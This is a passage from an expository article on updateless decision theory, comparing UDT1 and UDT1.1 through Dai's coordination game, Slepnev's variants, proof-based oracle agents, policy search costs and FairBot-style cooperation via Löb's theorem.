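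A bounded UDT1 agent may therefore find no exact utility for either action in Dai's game. From "agent(1) = A" it can easily prove that world() is 0 or 10, but the same holds for B. The agent then returns its default. If the default is the same fixed action on both observations, the copies match and get nothing, just as the oracle agent does with a common checking order. In other games the default may do worse than the oracle agent, because it need not be the best constant policy. Slepnev also allowed the agent to act randomly when the search finds nothing. If the copies choose between A and B with independent fair coins, each gets $5 on average, so in Dai's game an agent that finds no proof can do better than one that proves E.

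## Variants of the game and what each one tests

UDT1 might fail in Dai's game because the copies see different numbers, because two policies win instead of one, or because those two policies are equally good. Four related games separate these possible causes. Slepnev proposed three of the games in a discussion with Demski, and the fourth is the coin game, in which an agent has to agree with a simulation of itself.

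In all four variants, both players try to maximize the same payoff. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Every player is the oracle agent from the two-copy game. If the agent's checking order is the same on every observation (a shared order), it earns as much as the best constant policy. If the order is reversed on one of the two observations (a swapped order), it earns as much as the better of the two policies that give a different output on each observation.

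### Matching buttons

Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with a button 1 and a button 2. If both press 1, each wins $100. If both press 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they get nothing. Neither sees anything that the other does not, so the world program calls the agent without an input:

```
def world():
    alice = agent()
    bob = agent()
    if alice != bob:
        return 0
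    return 100 if alice == 1 else 200
```

The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, both press 1, and in the other, both press 2. Pressing 1 is stable even though it pays less, because if Bob presses 1, Alice gets $100 by doing the same and nothing by pressing 2. In a third equilibrium, each player presses 1 with probability 2/3 and they win about $67 on average. Predicting which equilibrium the players will reach requires some principle beyond ordinary game theory.

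Both calls in this variant are to agent(), so T proves that output 1 implies a utility of 100 and output 2 implies 200. UDT1 therefore presses 2 and wins $200. This shows that having several equilibria does not by itself make UDT1 fail.

The result is less secure if the rooms have numbers and the agent sees them. The calls are then agent(1) and agent(2), and T must prove that their outputs match. With a shared order, T can prove this, and the players still win $200. With a swapped order, T proves that the players press different buttons, so each button appears to be worth nothing, and the players get nothing.

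### Unequal prizes

Dai's original game has a tie between its two winning policies, AB and BA, so UDT1 might only lack a good way to break ties. Slepnev's next variant tests this by removing the tie. The copies again see the numbers 1 and 2 and have to return different outputs, but now both prefer one of the two policies to the other. Suppose AB pays each copy $10, BA pays each $5, and matching outputs pay nothing.

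AB and BA are both equilibria, but AB is better, paying $10. If both copies use the same order, the agent still earns $0, because T proves that the copies match and the agent compares only AA with BB. If one copy's order is reversed, the agent compares AB with BA and chooses AB. It makes no difference which copy has the reversed order, because AB and BA aren't tied.

AA and BB still tie at 0 in this version. We can remove that tie by paying each copy $1 when both return A. With a shared order, the agent then proves that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, returns A, and earns $1 when $10 was available. So a lack of tie-breaking cannot be the cause of the failure.

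### Obeying the experimenter

In Slepnev's third variant, Alice and Bob again have two buttons each, and an experimenter gives each of them an instruction, "press 1" or "press 2". The two instructions may be the same or different. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Slepnev did not say how likely each pair of instructions is. If all four pairs are equally likely, we can write the game as a program that returns the average:

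```
def world():
    total = 0
    for (a, b) in [(1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2)]:
        obeyed = (agent(a) == a) + (agent(b) == b)
        if obeyed == 2: total = total + 500
        if obeyed == 1: total = total + 100
    return total / 4
```

In this game's only equilibrium, both players obey. If Bob obeys, Alice gets $500 by obeying and $100 by disobeying. If Bob disobeys, she gets $100 by obeying and nothing by disobeying. Obeying is better for her whatever Bob does, and the same holds for him.

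With a shared order, UDT1 does not obey reliably. T proves that agent(1) = agent(2), so from an assumption about one instruction the agent can work out what happens on the other:

| Instructions | If agent(1) = 1 | If agent(1) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 500 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 and 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 500 |
| Average | 175 | 175 |

The last pair matters even though neither player hears "press 1" in it, because an updateless agent includes every pair in its calculation. Given the match, pressing 1 on instruction 1 implies pressing 1 on instruction 2.

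The agent breaks the tie in favour of button 1 and presses it whatever the experimenter says. It averages $175, the same as two players would by pressing buttons at random. Obeying the experimenter averages $500.

Changing the odds removes the tie and makes the behaviour look stranger. Suppose each instruction is independently "press 1" with probability 0.6. Always pressing 1 is then worth 0.36 × 500 + 0.48 × 100 = 228, and always pressing 2 is worth 0.16 × 500 + 0.48 × 100 = 128. A player who hears "press 2" presses button 1, having proved that it is worth $100 more.

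With a swapped order, T proves that agent(1) ≠ agent(2). Pressing 1 on instruction 1 then implies pressing 2 on instruction 2, which is worth 500. Pressing 2 on instruction 1 implies disobeying both instructions, which is worth 0, so the agent obeys. A programmer might produce this order by accident with the natural-looking rule "check the button in the instruction first".

The experimenter's instructions resemble the signals in a correlated equilibrium, a stable pattern in which players base their choices on related signals from outside the game. A reader of *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* gave the example of a traffic light, which lets one driver go while the other stops, and suggested that people without traffic lights might use some other shared signal, perhaps even the entrails that diviners read. The poster was suspicious of this explanation because such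 signals already have a meaning. The obedience game partly supports that suspicion. Its payoffs make each instruction's use clear, but an agent with a shared order still acts the same way on both instructions.

### Agreeing across a coin toss

In the coin game, the agent chooses between $10 and $20, and gets nothing unless its simulated twin, which sees the opposite side of the coin, chooses the same. If we treat the agent and its twin as two players, both choosing $10 is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing $20.

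This is the matching game with smaller prizes and an observation that the players would do best to ignore. It tests whether UDT1 fails merely because the copies see different things. UDT1 earns $20 with a shared order but $0 with a swapped one.

A UDT1 agent that relies on probabilities may take the $10, depending on its prior. Suppose it assigns probability p to its twin choosing $20, regardless of its own choice. Then choosing $20 has an expected value of 20p dollars and choosing $10 has an expected value of 10(1 − p) dollars, so the agent chooses $10 if p is below 1/3. The twin has the same prior, so it also chooses $10, as the agent thought likely.

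More generally, let q be the probability that the twin chooses $20 if the agent does, and r the probability that the twin chooses $10 if the agent does. The agent takes the $10 if r is more than twice q. If the agent is certain that the twin will match its choice, q and r are both 1, and it takes the $20. The proof-based agent is certain of this because it and its twin share a checking order.

### The results side by side

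All amounts are what each player earns, on average where chance is involved:

| Game | Shared order | Swapped order | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's original game | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Matching buttons | 200 | 0 (only possible if the rooms have numbers) | 200 |
| Unequal prizes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Obeying the experimenter | 175 | 500 | 500 |
| Coin game | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A shared order wins when the best policy ignores the observation, and a swapped order wins when the best policy responds to it. The number of equilibria doesn't predict the result. With a shared order, UDT1 succeeds in two games that each have two equilibria and fails in the obedience game, which has one.

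In every row, one of the two orders reaches the best policy, because each order covers two of the four policies. But the programmer would have to know the game in advance to pick the right order. For either order, someone could write a world program that gives utility only for a policy the agent does not compare, and the agent would get none.

In classical game theory, three of the four variants are the same game. In matching buttons, unequal prizes and the coin game, two combinations of choices win a prize, one twice as large as the other, and the rest win nothing. Only the names of the options and the size of the prizes differ. If we number the rooms in the matching game and swap the labels on Bob's buttons, we get the game with unequal prizes, with prizes 20 times as large. UDT1 with a shared order wins the top prize before the swap and nothing after it.

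One reader of the identifiability post replied that which games count as the same depends on our purposes, since we can choose which features a relabelling must preserve. The poster answered that this explained nothing, since one could say the same if the right move in the prisoner's dilemma depended on sunspots. For the oracle agent, at least, we know that the relevant feature is how the checking orders pair the options.

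For comparison, a much cruder, optimistic agent wins all four variants. For each output, it uses only the world program to find the highest utility it could get with that output, treating its outputs on other observations as open. It then returns the output with the highest such utility. In the game with unequal prizes, copy 1 could get 10 by returning A but only 5 by returning B, and the reverse is true for copy 2, so the copies return A and B and win $10. In the obedience game, the agent could get 500 by obeying instruction 1 and at most 175 by disobeying it.

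The optimistic rule fails in Dai's original game, where A and B both leave a utility of 10 possible on either number. If both copies break the tie in favour of A, they get nothing, so ties are the problem for this agent, though not for UDT1. The rule also fails in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent takes both boxes if it treats the output of agent2() as open. It succeeds in the variants because the highest utility that an output leaves possible is the utility of some policy, so the agent is in effect comparing policies. UDT1 replaces those possibilities with a theorem about what its copy will do, and in the obedience game this prevents it from finding the $500.

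### Reaching equilibria or selecting them

Slepnev used these games to argue about what problem UDT1.1, Dai's correction, fixes. UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it earns the amounts in the last column of the table. Slepnev had suggested that players who all want the same thing could follow the Nash equilibrium with the highest payoff, which would solve Dai's game if they had a way to break ties. Demski replied that adding a tie-breaking rule seemed to be basically what UDT1.1 does. Slepnev answered that every decision theory needs such a rule, and offered the game with unequal prizes as a case where UDT1 fails anyway.

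Demski had taken "tie-breaking" to mean equilibrium selection, or how players settle on one of several equilibria. Slepnev then produced the other two games. Matching buttons requires the players to select an equilibrium, and UDT1 can do so. The obedience game has only one equilibrium, but UDT1 cannot reach it. He concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but does not select among them.

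Demski was not convinced, arguing that if all players have the same payoffs, the best policy is also a Nash equilibrium, so choosing the best policy can count as choosing an equilibrium. He suspected that even matching buttons needs UDT1.1 if we want a strong guarantee. UDT1 might solve that game if it believed that Alice and Bob would act alike, but he saw no mechanism that would systematically lead it to such beliefs. He also didn't see why UDT1 should fail the obedience game, since obeying is better unless the agent thinks its obeying is negatively correlated with its copy's.

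The proof model produces this correlation when the instructions differ. Suppose Alice hears "press 1" and Bob hears "press 2". Alice obeys if agent(1) = 1, and Bob obeys if agent(2) = 2. With a shared order, T proves that agent(1) = agent(2), so Alice obeys exactly when Bob disobeys. If this were the only pair of instructions in the world program, T would prove that each button is worth 100. Both players would press 1, and each would get $100 when $500 was available.

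When the instructions are the same, the players obey or disobey together. Under the policy of always pressing 1, exactly one player obeys when the instructions differ. These two effects cancel over all four pairs, so learning that Alice obeyed gives no information about Bob. But the correlation does not cancel when the agent compares outputs, because obeying instruction 1 always goes with disobeying instruction 2. This reduces the value of obeying from as much as 500 to 175.

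Demski's "unless" turns out to be a demanding condition for an agent that uses probabilities. Let c be the probability that the agent obeys instruction 2 if it obeys instruction 1, and d the probability that it obeys instruction 2 if it disobeys instruction 1. With equally likely instructions, the two outputs on instruction 1 are worth

$$\text{obey: } 175+325c \qquad\qquad \text{disobey: } 175d$$

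Obeying is worth at least 175, and disobeying is worth at most 175. They tie only if c = 0 and d = 1, meaning the agent is certain of a match. With any doubt it obeys, and so does its copy. In the version where "press 1" has probability 0.6, an agent that hears "press 2" needs more doubt before it obeys. If it is certain that disobeying goes with pressing 1 on both instructions, it obeys only if it assigns a probability above about 27 percent to also obeying instruction 1 when it obeys instruction 2.

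Demski is right that a UDT1 agent with a moderately uncertain intuition would obey, and Slepnev is right about the agent that relies on proofs. Slepnev attributed their disagreement to this difference. Demski was thinking of agents with a mathematical intuition, while Slepnev preferred proofs because they separate what we know about the theories from what we hope they would do. He allowed that the distinction between UDT1 and UDT1.1 might become less clear in Demski's setting, but thought nobody could tell until someone formalised the intuition. He had attributed UDT1's failure to the lack of an easy proof, but with an oracle the agent does find a proof, and the proven value is 175.

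Demski later wrote about the same difficulty in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, which includes an analogy that helps to explain where the agent's certainty comes from. Demski compares the stage-by-stage method for calculating the outputs of oracle agents to a game that the players repeat, in which they treat whatever has held so far as a rule. He was not confident that the analogy is a good one, but it fits the obedience game well:

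| Stage | Shared order: output on 1, output on 2 | Average | Swapped order: output on 1, output on 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 175 | 1, 2 | 500 |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 175 | 2, 1 | 0 |
| 2 and later | 1, 1 | 175 | 1, 2 | 500 |

At stages 0 and 1, the chicken rule makes the agent try each output once. With a shared checking order, it tries always pressing 1 and always pressing 2, so it has no "experience" of obeying both instructions. With a swapped order, it tries obeying both and disobeying both, and from then on it obeys. The rule is the kind of mechanism Demski said was missing, because it leads the agent to firm beliefs about correlation in every such game. But those beliefs depend on the order the programmer chose, so Demski's worry about guarantees still applies once the players have something to observe. The worry does not apply to matching buttons as Slepnev described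 it, because both presses are the value of agent() and no checking order could make them differ.

The proof model supports Slepnev's description on the main question. UDT1 selects the best of the policies it compares. In matching buttons, it chooses the equilibrium worth $200 over the one worth $100. In the game with unequal prizes, it chooses AB over BA when the order is swapped. UDT1.1 also chooses the policy with the highest proven utility, but it compares all the policies instead of two.

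Demski's description is harder to apply to the failures, because UDT1's behavior in them is often not an equilibrium. With a shared order and unequal prizes, both copies return A, and copy 2 could gain $10 by switching to B alone. In the obedience game, a player who hears "press 2" and presses 1 would do better to obey. Demski raised this possibility himself when he asked whether UDT1.1 was meant to ensure that the players reach some equilibrium rather than to select a particular one.

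The best policy isn't always an equilibrium either, if outputs are deterministic. Without the numbers in Dai's game, both copies run agent() with no input, so their outputs match and every policy earns 0. Yet either copy could gain $10 if it alone switched. Demski's identification holds when each copy has its own observation, as in the game with numbers, because a switch by one copy is then a different policy, which can't earn more than the best one.

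In his later post, Demski says the benefit of UDT1.1 is ensuring that an agent can "hunt stag with itself". In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone. A proof-based UDT1 agent with a shared order already hunts stag with its copy, because T proves that the two make the same choice and that the stag is worth more than the hare. With a swapped order, T proves that one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. An agent that uses probabilities may hunt hare because it expects its copy to do so.

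## Proving the utility of a whole policy

An agent that follows UDT1.1, Dai's correction, does the following when it receives observation x:

1. It puts x aside.
2. It works out the utility of every policy it could follow.
3. It picks the policy with the highest utility, f*, and settles ties by a fixed order.
4. It returns f*(x), the output that f* assigns to x.

Slepnev describes the second step for an agent that relies on proofs. The agent looks for proofs that if all its instances, whatever they observe, use a certain mapping from observations to actions, a certain utility follows. With observations 1 to n, each statement has the form

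$$\text{agent}(1)=f(1)\;\wedge\;\dots\;\wedge\;\text{agent}(n)=f(n)\;\rightarrow\;\text{world}()=u$$

where ∧ means "and". We can shorten the premise to "the agent follows f".

McAllister gives the version for an agent with a mathematical intuition. Here M takes a policy f and a combination of histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would have those histories if the agent implemented f. The value of a policy is

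$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

The observation does not appear in this formula, so an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

This change also removes the freedom in choosing M that left McAllister's argument with Nesov unresolved. Under UDT1, eight of M's sixteen values in Dai's two-copy game were open, and some choices of those values gave agents that win while others gave agents that lose. M also has sixteen values under UDT1.1, one for each pair of a policy and a history. But a policy fixes both copies' outputs, so it is consistent with only one of the four histories. If M assigns probability 0 to the other three histories for each policy, all sixteen values are determined.

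The policies AA, AB, BA and BB are then worth 0, 10, 10 and 0. If AB comes before BA in the agent's order, both copies pick AB. The copy that sees 1 returns A, the copy that sees 2 returns B, and each gets $10.

UDT1 failed because its shared tie-breaking rule applied to outputs, so both copies returned the same one. In UDT1.1 the rule applies to policies, and a single policy can give the two copies different outputs. The copies are certain to pick the same policy because nothing they calculate before the final step depends on their numbers. Reversing the tie-breaking order on observation 2 made UDT1 succeed, but it would make UDT1.1 fail, because copy 1 would pick the policy AB and return A, while copy 2 would pick BA and also return A.

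An agent that doesn't update on its observations can still use them. Demski and colleagues show this with a counterfactual mugging in which the agent first watches some practice tosses of a coin that may be biased, with every bias equally likely. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads.

In one version, Omega considers what the agent would have done after the same practice tosses. If those tosses put the probability of heads at h, a policy of paying gains 100(1 − h) and costs 10h on average, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying across all the practice results it might have seen. The best policy is then to pay regardless of the practice tosses. UDT1.1 chooses its policy before any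 toss in both versions, but the best policy depends on the practice tosses only in the first.

### The oracle agent with policies

The oracle agent needs few changes to search over policies:

```
def agent(x):
    # Step 1: play chicken
    for each policy f:
        if T proves "the agent does not follow f":
            return f(x)
    # Step 2: find a utility for every policy
    for each policy f:
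        find u such that T proves "the agent follows f implies world() = u"
        if no such u exists:
            give up
    # Step 3: choose a policy, then look up the output
    let f* be the policy with the largest u
    return f*(x)
```

The agent uses x only to look up an output, so every copy makes the same oracle queries. T therefore needs to assume only that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, which is the weak assumption that was enough for Newcomb's problem. The two lemmas carry over as follows.

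*Lemma 1. T proves a utility for every policy.*

This holds if the world program depends on the agent only through calls on a finite list of observations, and the rest is a computation that halts. The premise "the agent follows f" gives the value of every call, so T can prove what the program returns. In Dai's game, following AB means that agent(1) = A and agent(2) = B. The two values differ, so world() = 10. UDT1's premise gave the value of only one of the two calls.

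*Lemma 2. If T is sound, it proves no other utility for any policy.*

Suppose T proves that following AB implies world() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this means T proves that following AB implies 10 = 42, so T proves that the agent does not follow AB. In step 1, every copy then acts on the first policy that T refutes, which is AB or an earlier one. The copies together follow a policy that T proved they would not follow, so T is unsound.

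If T is sound, the agent therefore reaches step 3 with the correct utility for every policy, and no policy does better than the one it follows. The order of the policies affects only how the agent breaks ties, whereas in UDT1 the checking order determined which policies the agent compared.

The chicken rule has to apply to whole policies. Consider an agent that searches over policies but plays chicken only with its own output. It checks A before B, and it tries a utility of 0 first for every policy. Suppose T proves that the two copies match. T then refutes AB and BA, so each of them implies any utility, including 0. The agent records 0 for all four policies, and both copies pick AA, the first on the list. If the chicken rule makes them act earlier, they still match, because T refutes the same outputs for both. So if T proves that the copies match, they match. By Löb's theorem, T does prove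 that they match, and each copy gets nothing. Playing chicken with policies prevents this, because if T refuted AB, the copies would follow AB or another refuted policy.

The stage-by-stage method from provability logic gives the same result for the agent that plays chicken with policies:

| Stage | Policy followed | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AA | 0 |
| 1 | AB | 10 |
| 2 | BA | 10 |
| 3 | BB | 0 |
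| 4 and later | AB | 10 |

The chicken rule makes the agent follow each policy once, in order. From stage 4 on, T counts as refuting none of them, and the agent chooses the one with the best payoff.

Searching over policies also helps when the agent has a limit on proof length instead of an oracle. One UDT1 copy could then miss the counterpart of a proof that the other found, but two UDT1.1 copies with the same limit search for and find the same proofs. In Dai's game, these proofs are about as short as the ones in Newcomb's problem.

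### The cost of comparing policies

With two outputs, there are 1,024 policies for ten observations, 1,048,576 for twenty, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. UDT1 evaluates two outputs in each case. If an observation is a string of ten binary digits, there are 1,024 possible observations and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ policies.

In *UDT1.01* (2024), Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, notes that the computation needed to search every policy is doubly exponential in the length of the agent's history. He argues that no clever search can avoid this in general. For any policy, someone could write a world that gives a good outcome to an agent that follows the policy exactly and a terrible outcome to every other agent, so a search that skips a policy may miss the only good one.

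The agent also needs a list of possible observations before it can list its policies. Soares and Fallenstein take this list as given, as they do the set of actions.

The agent needs much less computation when utility is a sum of terms that each depend on only one output. The best policy then consists of the best output for each observation, chosen separately. The first version of the biased-coin problem has this form. With ten practice tosses, the agent can make 1,024 separate decisions about whether to pay, one for each sequence of results, instead of comparing 10³⁰⁸ policies.

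UDT1 does not automatically benefit when the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one output. Suppose the world program pays $1 if agent(1) = A and another $2 if agent(2) = B. The best policy, AB, earns $3. With a shared checking order, T proves that both copies return the same output, so UDT1 compares $1 for A with $2 for B and returns B on both observations. Choosing each output separately requires holding the other outputs fixed, which UDT1 does not do.

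Choosing a policy instead of an output does not remove the problem of false premises. An agent follows exactly one policy, so with 1,024 policies, 1,023 of the utility implications it compares have false premises. When only one observation is possible, a policy is just an output, so UDT1.1 still faces the 5-and-10 problem and needs the chicken rule or some other way to exclude spurious proofs. Troll Bridge is no easier for UDT1.1 either, because the missing proof there concerns the consistency of T, not a second observation.

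### Best policies and equilibria

When each copy has its own observation and all copies share a utility function, the best policy is a Nash equilibrium. If one copy alone changes its action, the result is another policy, which can't have higher utility than the best one.

A stag hunt with a shared payoff shows that the converse fails. Two hunters split their catch equally. Together they can catch a stag worth 10. A hunter who goes after hares always brings back 2.

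| Policy | Hunter 1 | Hunter 2 | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | Stag | Stag | 10 |
| SH | Stag | Hare | 2 |
| HS | Hare | Stag | 2 |
| HH | Hare | Hare | 4 |

SS and HH are both equilibria. If both hunters are hunting hares, either one would reduce the total from 4 to 2 by switching to stag alone. UDT1.1 ranks the four policies and chooses SS. Suppose instead that a hunter ranks only its own options and thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, whatever it does itself. It expects a total of 2 + 8p from hunting stag and 4 − 2p from hunting hares, so it hunts hares if p is below 1/5.

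Jessica Taylor proved a more general version of this relation for agents without memory. In her model, the agent moves through a series of states and acts only on what it currently observes, which may be the same in several states. A policy is locally optimal if every action it sometimes takes is the best one for that observation when the rest of the policy stays fixed. To judge which action is best, the agent gives each state it might be in a probability proportional to how often it expects to visit that state. This weighting is the self-indication assumption from the theory of self-locating belief, and choosing actions this way amounts to causal decision theory with those probabilities.

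Taylor showed that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal. Her proof considers changing the policy so that, on some observation, one action becomes slightly more likely and another slightly less likely. The effect on total expected utility is a sum over the states where the agent sees that observation, with each state weighted by its expected number of visits. If a policy is not locally optimal, some such change increases total expected utility, so the policy is not globally optimal.

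A variant of the absent-minded driver problem shows how weak the local condition is. A driver passes two intersections that look identical, and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected utility is

$$(1-p)+2p^2$$

The best policy is always to continue, which is worth 2. Always leaving is worth only 1, but it is also locally optimal. A driver with that policy knows he is at the first intersection, and if he continued just once, he would leave at the second and get 0. Continuing with probability 1/4 also meets the condition, because the two actions then look equally good, but it is worth 0.875, the lowest value for any p.

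Both intersections produce the same observation, so an agent that proves the consequences of its output can handle this problem, even under UDT1. If agent() returns "continue", the agent continues at both intersections and gets 2. Taylor's local test considers changing the action on one visit while the other stays fixed, as causal decision theory would. Her model also requires any predictor to work by running a copy of the agent. She did not know how to extend the result to cases that depend on logical relations, such as when the agent simulates its own predictor.

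Slepnev wanted his rule to be usable in practice. Under this rule, players with the same utility function should follow the simplest of the best equilibria, whatever they learn during play. The rule does not refer to the player's own algorithm. Slepnev had long told people that UDT was unusable in real life because it required detailed theorems about other people's minds, but this version does not.

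Slepnev first claimed that a player could adopt the rule without assuming that the others used it. A reader objected that following the best equilibrium can be a mistake if the other players have already settled on something else. In the stag hunt, a hunter whose partner has gone after hares gets 2 by waiting for the stag and 4 by hunting hares too. Slepnev accepted a weaker claim, that a player is justified in assuming the others follow the rule, but said he was "very unsure about this idea" and kept changing his mind.

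Simplicity has to break ties, such as the one between AB and BA in Dai's game, so the players need the same standard of simplicity. This standard serves the same purpose as UDT1.1's fixed order of policies. Copies of one program share such an order automatically, but independent players may not.

### Policy choice in related theories

Choosing by policy is older than UDT. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to David Gauthier's 1994 work and a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and they note a similar procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010.

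Soares and Fallenstein's own example is a blackmailer who predicts the agent perfectly. He can release a computer virus that costs the agent at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he expects the agent to pay. An agent that takes the virus as given pays, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing at least $150 million. An agent that compares policies sees that a policy of paying loses $100 million, while refusing loses nothing because the blackmailer then never releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein argue that comparing policies can never do worse than taking observations as given, because an agent that compares policies can always choose to act as if it took its observations as given.

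This example supports updateless choice but does not distinguish UDT1.1 from UDT1, since only the response to the virus matters. Choosing between policies is not enough by itself to make an agent refuse. Suppose the blackmailer bases his prediction on an old copy of the agent's source code. A causal agent that compares policies believes it cannot influence the copy, so it still pays. To refuse, it must also recognise that the same algorithm produces both its own choice and the copy's.

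Slepnev complained that two later theories, one of them Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, had "mystifyingly dropped" the comparison of policies and gone back to UDT1. Functional decision theory's main formula does range over actions, and LessWrong's article on UDT has also stated that the theory lacks the UDT1.1 correction. But Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a footnote that they prefer a version that iterates over policies, and that the difference matters in certain problems with several agents, though not in the ones their paper discusses. The omission was therefore a simplification. One reader suggested including policies in the theory's graphs by adding a node for the policy, making every individual decision depend on it, and varying that node.

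The other theory is Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, in which an agent finds all the decisions linked to its own and acts as if it controlled them together. This is equivalent to choosing a policy when the linked agents see the same thing. But when they see different things, as in Dai's game, the result depends on how the agent thinks their decisions are linked, which is also where UDT1 goes wrong. Slepnev's complaint seems fairer here.

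### Trying to avoid the full search

In his sequence, Appel looks for something between the two versions of UDT, which a limited agent could run. He first restricts the worlds the agent has to handle. In the worlds he allows, changing the agent's behaviour in one situation changes the probability of the next observation by the same amount whatever the agent does in other situations. The count of numbers needed to describe such a world is exponential in the length of the history, instead of doubly exponential.

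Even this does not let the agent choose each output separately. In Diffractor's "Surprise Game", an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The expected utility is

$$0.5(1-p)+p(1-p)=0.5+0.5p-p^2$$

The utility is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Each probability in the game changes linearly with p, but the utility does not, so whether the agent gains by fighting a little more often depends on how often it already fights.

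Appel therefore settles for gradual improvement. The agent starts with beliefs about its overall policy, works out which output would be worth returning slightly more often in its present situation, and returns that output. If its beliefs about itself are accurate, repeating this process should lead to a policy that no small change would improve.

In the stag hunt, this approach can miss the best policy. If each hunter goes after the stag with probability p, the expected catch is 10p² − 4p + 4, which falls as p rises from 0 to 1/5. Hunters who start below 1/5 will therefore improve their expected catch by lowering p until they reach HH, and they will stay there. Appel expects such traps to matter less when there are very many situations, because there are then very many directions in which to improve, but this is an unproven hope based on experience with similar methods.

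Appel also separates observations that an agent can plan for from those it cannot. Choosing a good policy takes long calculations, and the agent learns their results only as it goes. Planning a response to every possible result would require a larger table of responses and still more calculations to fill it in. UDT1.01 is meant to use these unplanned results without doing worse than a simple commitment made in advance. Appel reports a proof that, in any situation the agent can plan for, mixing in a little of UDT1.01 improves the agent's behaviour at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. He calls the proof's assumptions "concerningly strong". The sequence's page lists only five of its ten planned posts, and the algorithm is due in the eighth.

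Demski and colleagues return to single outputs for a different reason, to ask when an agent that can rewrite itself would not prefer to. If a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it produces, a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Instead of rewriting itself to return b on some later observation, it could follow a policy that returns b there, and the two would be equally good.

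They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice that covers everything, so it never has to trust a later decision it cannot predict. They also think it unrealistic to build a powerful agent that settles its response to every observation in one calculation. They therefore prefer UDT1, but their own example shows that it needs an extra assumption. An agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, losing its memory in between, but is told which attempt it is on. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. As in the coin game, the agent settles for the smaller prize if it is confident enough that its other choice will do the same, here if it gives red a probability above 2/3. If it could, it would rather press green and rewrite itself to press green the other time too, which pays $10.

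They rule this out by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, then each of its outputs, considered alone, also looks to the agent at least as good as the actual output. This assumption fails in the button game, where two greens are better than two reds but green looks worse than red on each attempt.

A tie can leave the agent stuck with an inferior policy even when the assumption holds, although Demski and colleagues take the assumption to rule this out. In Dai's game, suppose the agent cannot rewrite itself and its beliefs are symmetric between A and B. Every output then looks equally good on both numbers, so the assumption holds, but an agent that breaks ties in favour of A still gets nothing.

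In a further theorem in the paper, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. It knows that its other choices follow UDT1, but not what they will be, and each rewrite can change only one output. This setup requires the agent to expect its choices on different observations to fit together, and not to underestimate how good the best combination will be. Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

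## Players with different programs, payoffs or computing power

UDT1.1 finds the best policy when every player is a copy of the same agent, because the premise "the agent follows f" then settles what each player does. This stops working if one player runs a different program. Suppose such a program replaces the second copy in Dai's game:

```
def world():
    if agent(1) != other(2):
        return 10
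    return 0
```

Both programs are designed to make world() return as much as possible. If the agent follows policy AB, then agent(1) = A and agent(2) = B, but world() never calls agent(2). Unless T can prove something about other(2), it can prove only that world() returns 0 or 10, and the same is true for the other three policies. A proof that the two programs always return the same output would solve this, as it did in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, but programs by different authors may return different outputs.

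McAllister pointed out that the labels 1 and 2 have an obvious order. He imagined that Omega instead gives one player a spade and the other a club. Players with different code may represent these symbols differently, so they may not put them in the same order.

Readers suggested conflicting conventions for ordering the suits. Bridge players rank spades above clubs, while alphabetical order puts clubs first. If each player takes A when its own suit comes first and B otherwise, a spade player using the bridge order and a club player using the alphabet both take A and get nothing. One reader found 4,090 web results for the list that starts with spades and 2,950 for the reverse list. If two players chose their orders independently in those proportions, they would agree about 51 percent of the time and earn $5.13 on average, compared with $5 from tossing coins.

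### What reading the other program adds

McAllister thought his problem would disappear if each player could read the other's source code, and in some cases it does. If other(2) is just "return B", the agent can prove this and return A. The players could also compare their source code and let the player whose program comes first alphabetically take A, which always works if the programs have different texts. But both programmers would have to adopt this rule, so they would face a coordination problem of their own.

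Without a shared rule, each program has to predict the other while the other is predicting it. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ends. A reader of Dai's post suggested that players without common code could still coordinate by predicting each other, but Dai replied that he didn't see how this could work.

Barasz and colleagues showed how it can work in the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier authors had written a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but it defects against a program that differs from it in a single character. FairBot instead asks what the opponent will do:

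```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if T proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return C
    return D
```

If T is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, and defects otherwise.

Löb's theorem settles whether two FairBots with different code cooperate. Let P be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and Q the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

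1. From the first program, T proves "if T proves Q, then P".
2. From the second program, T proves "if T proves P, then Q".
3. Suppose T proves "P and Q". Then T proves P and T proves Q, so by lines 1 and 2, both are true.
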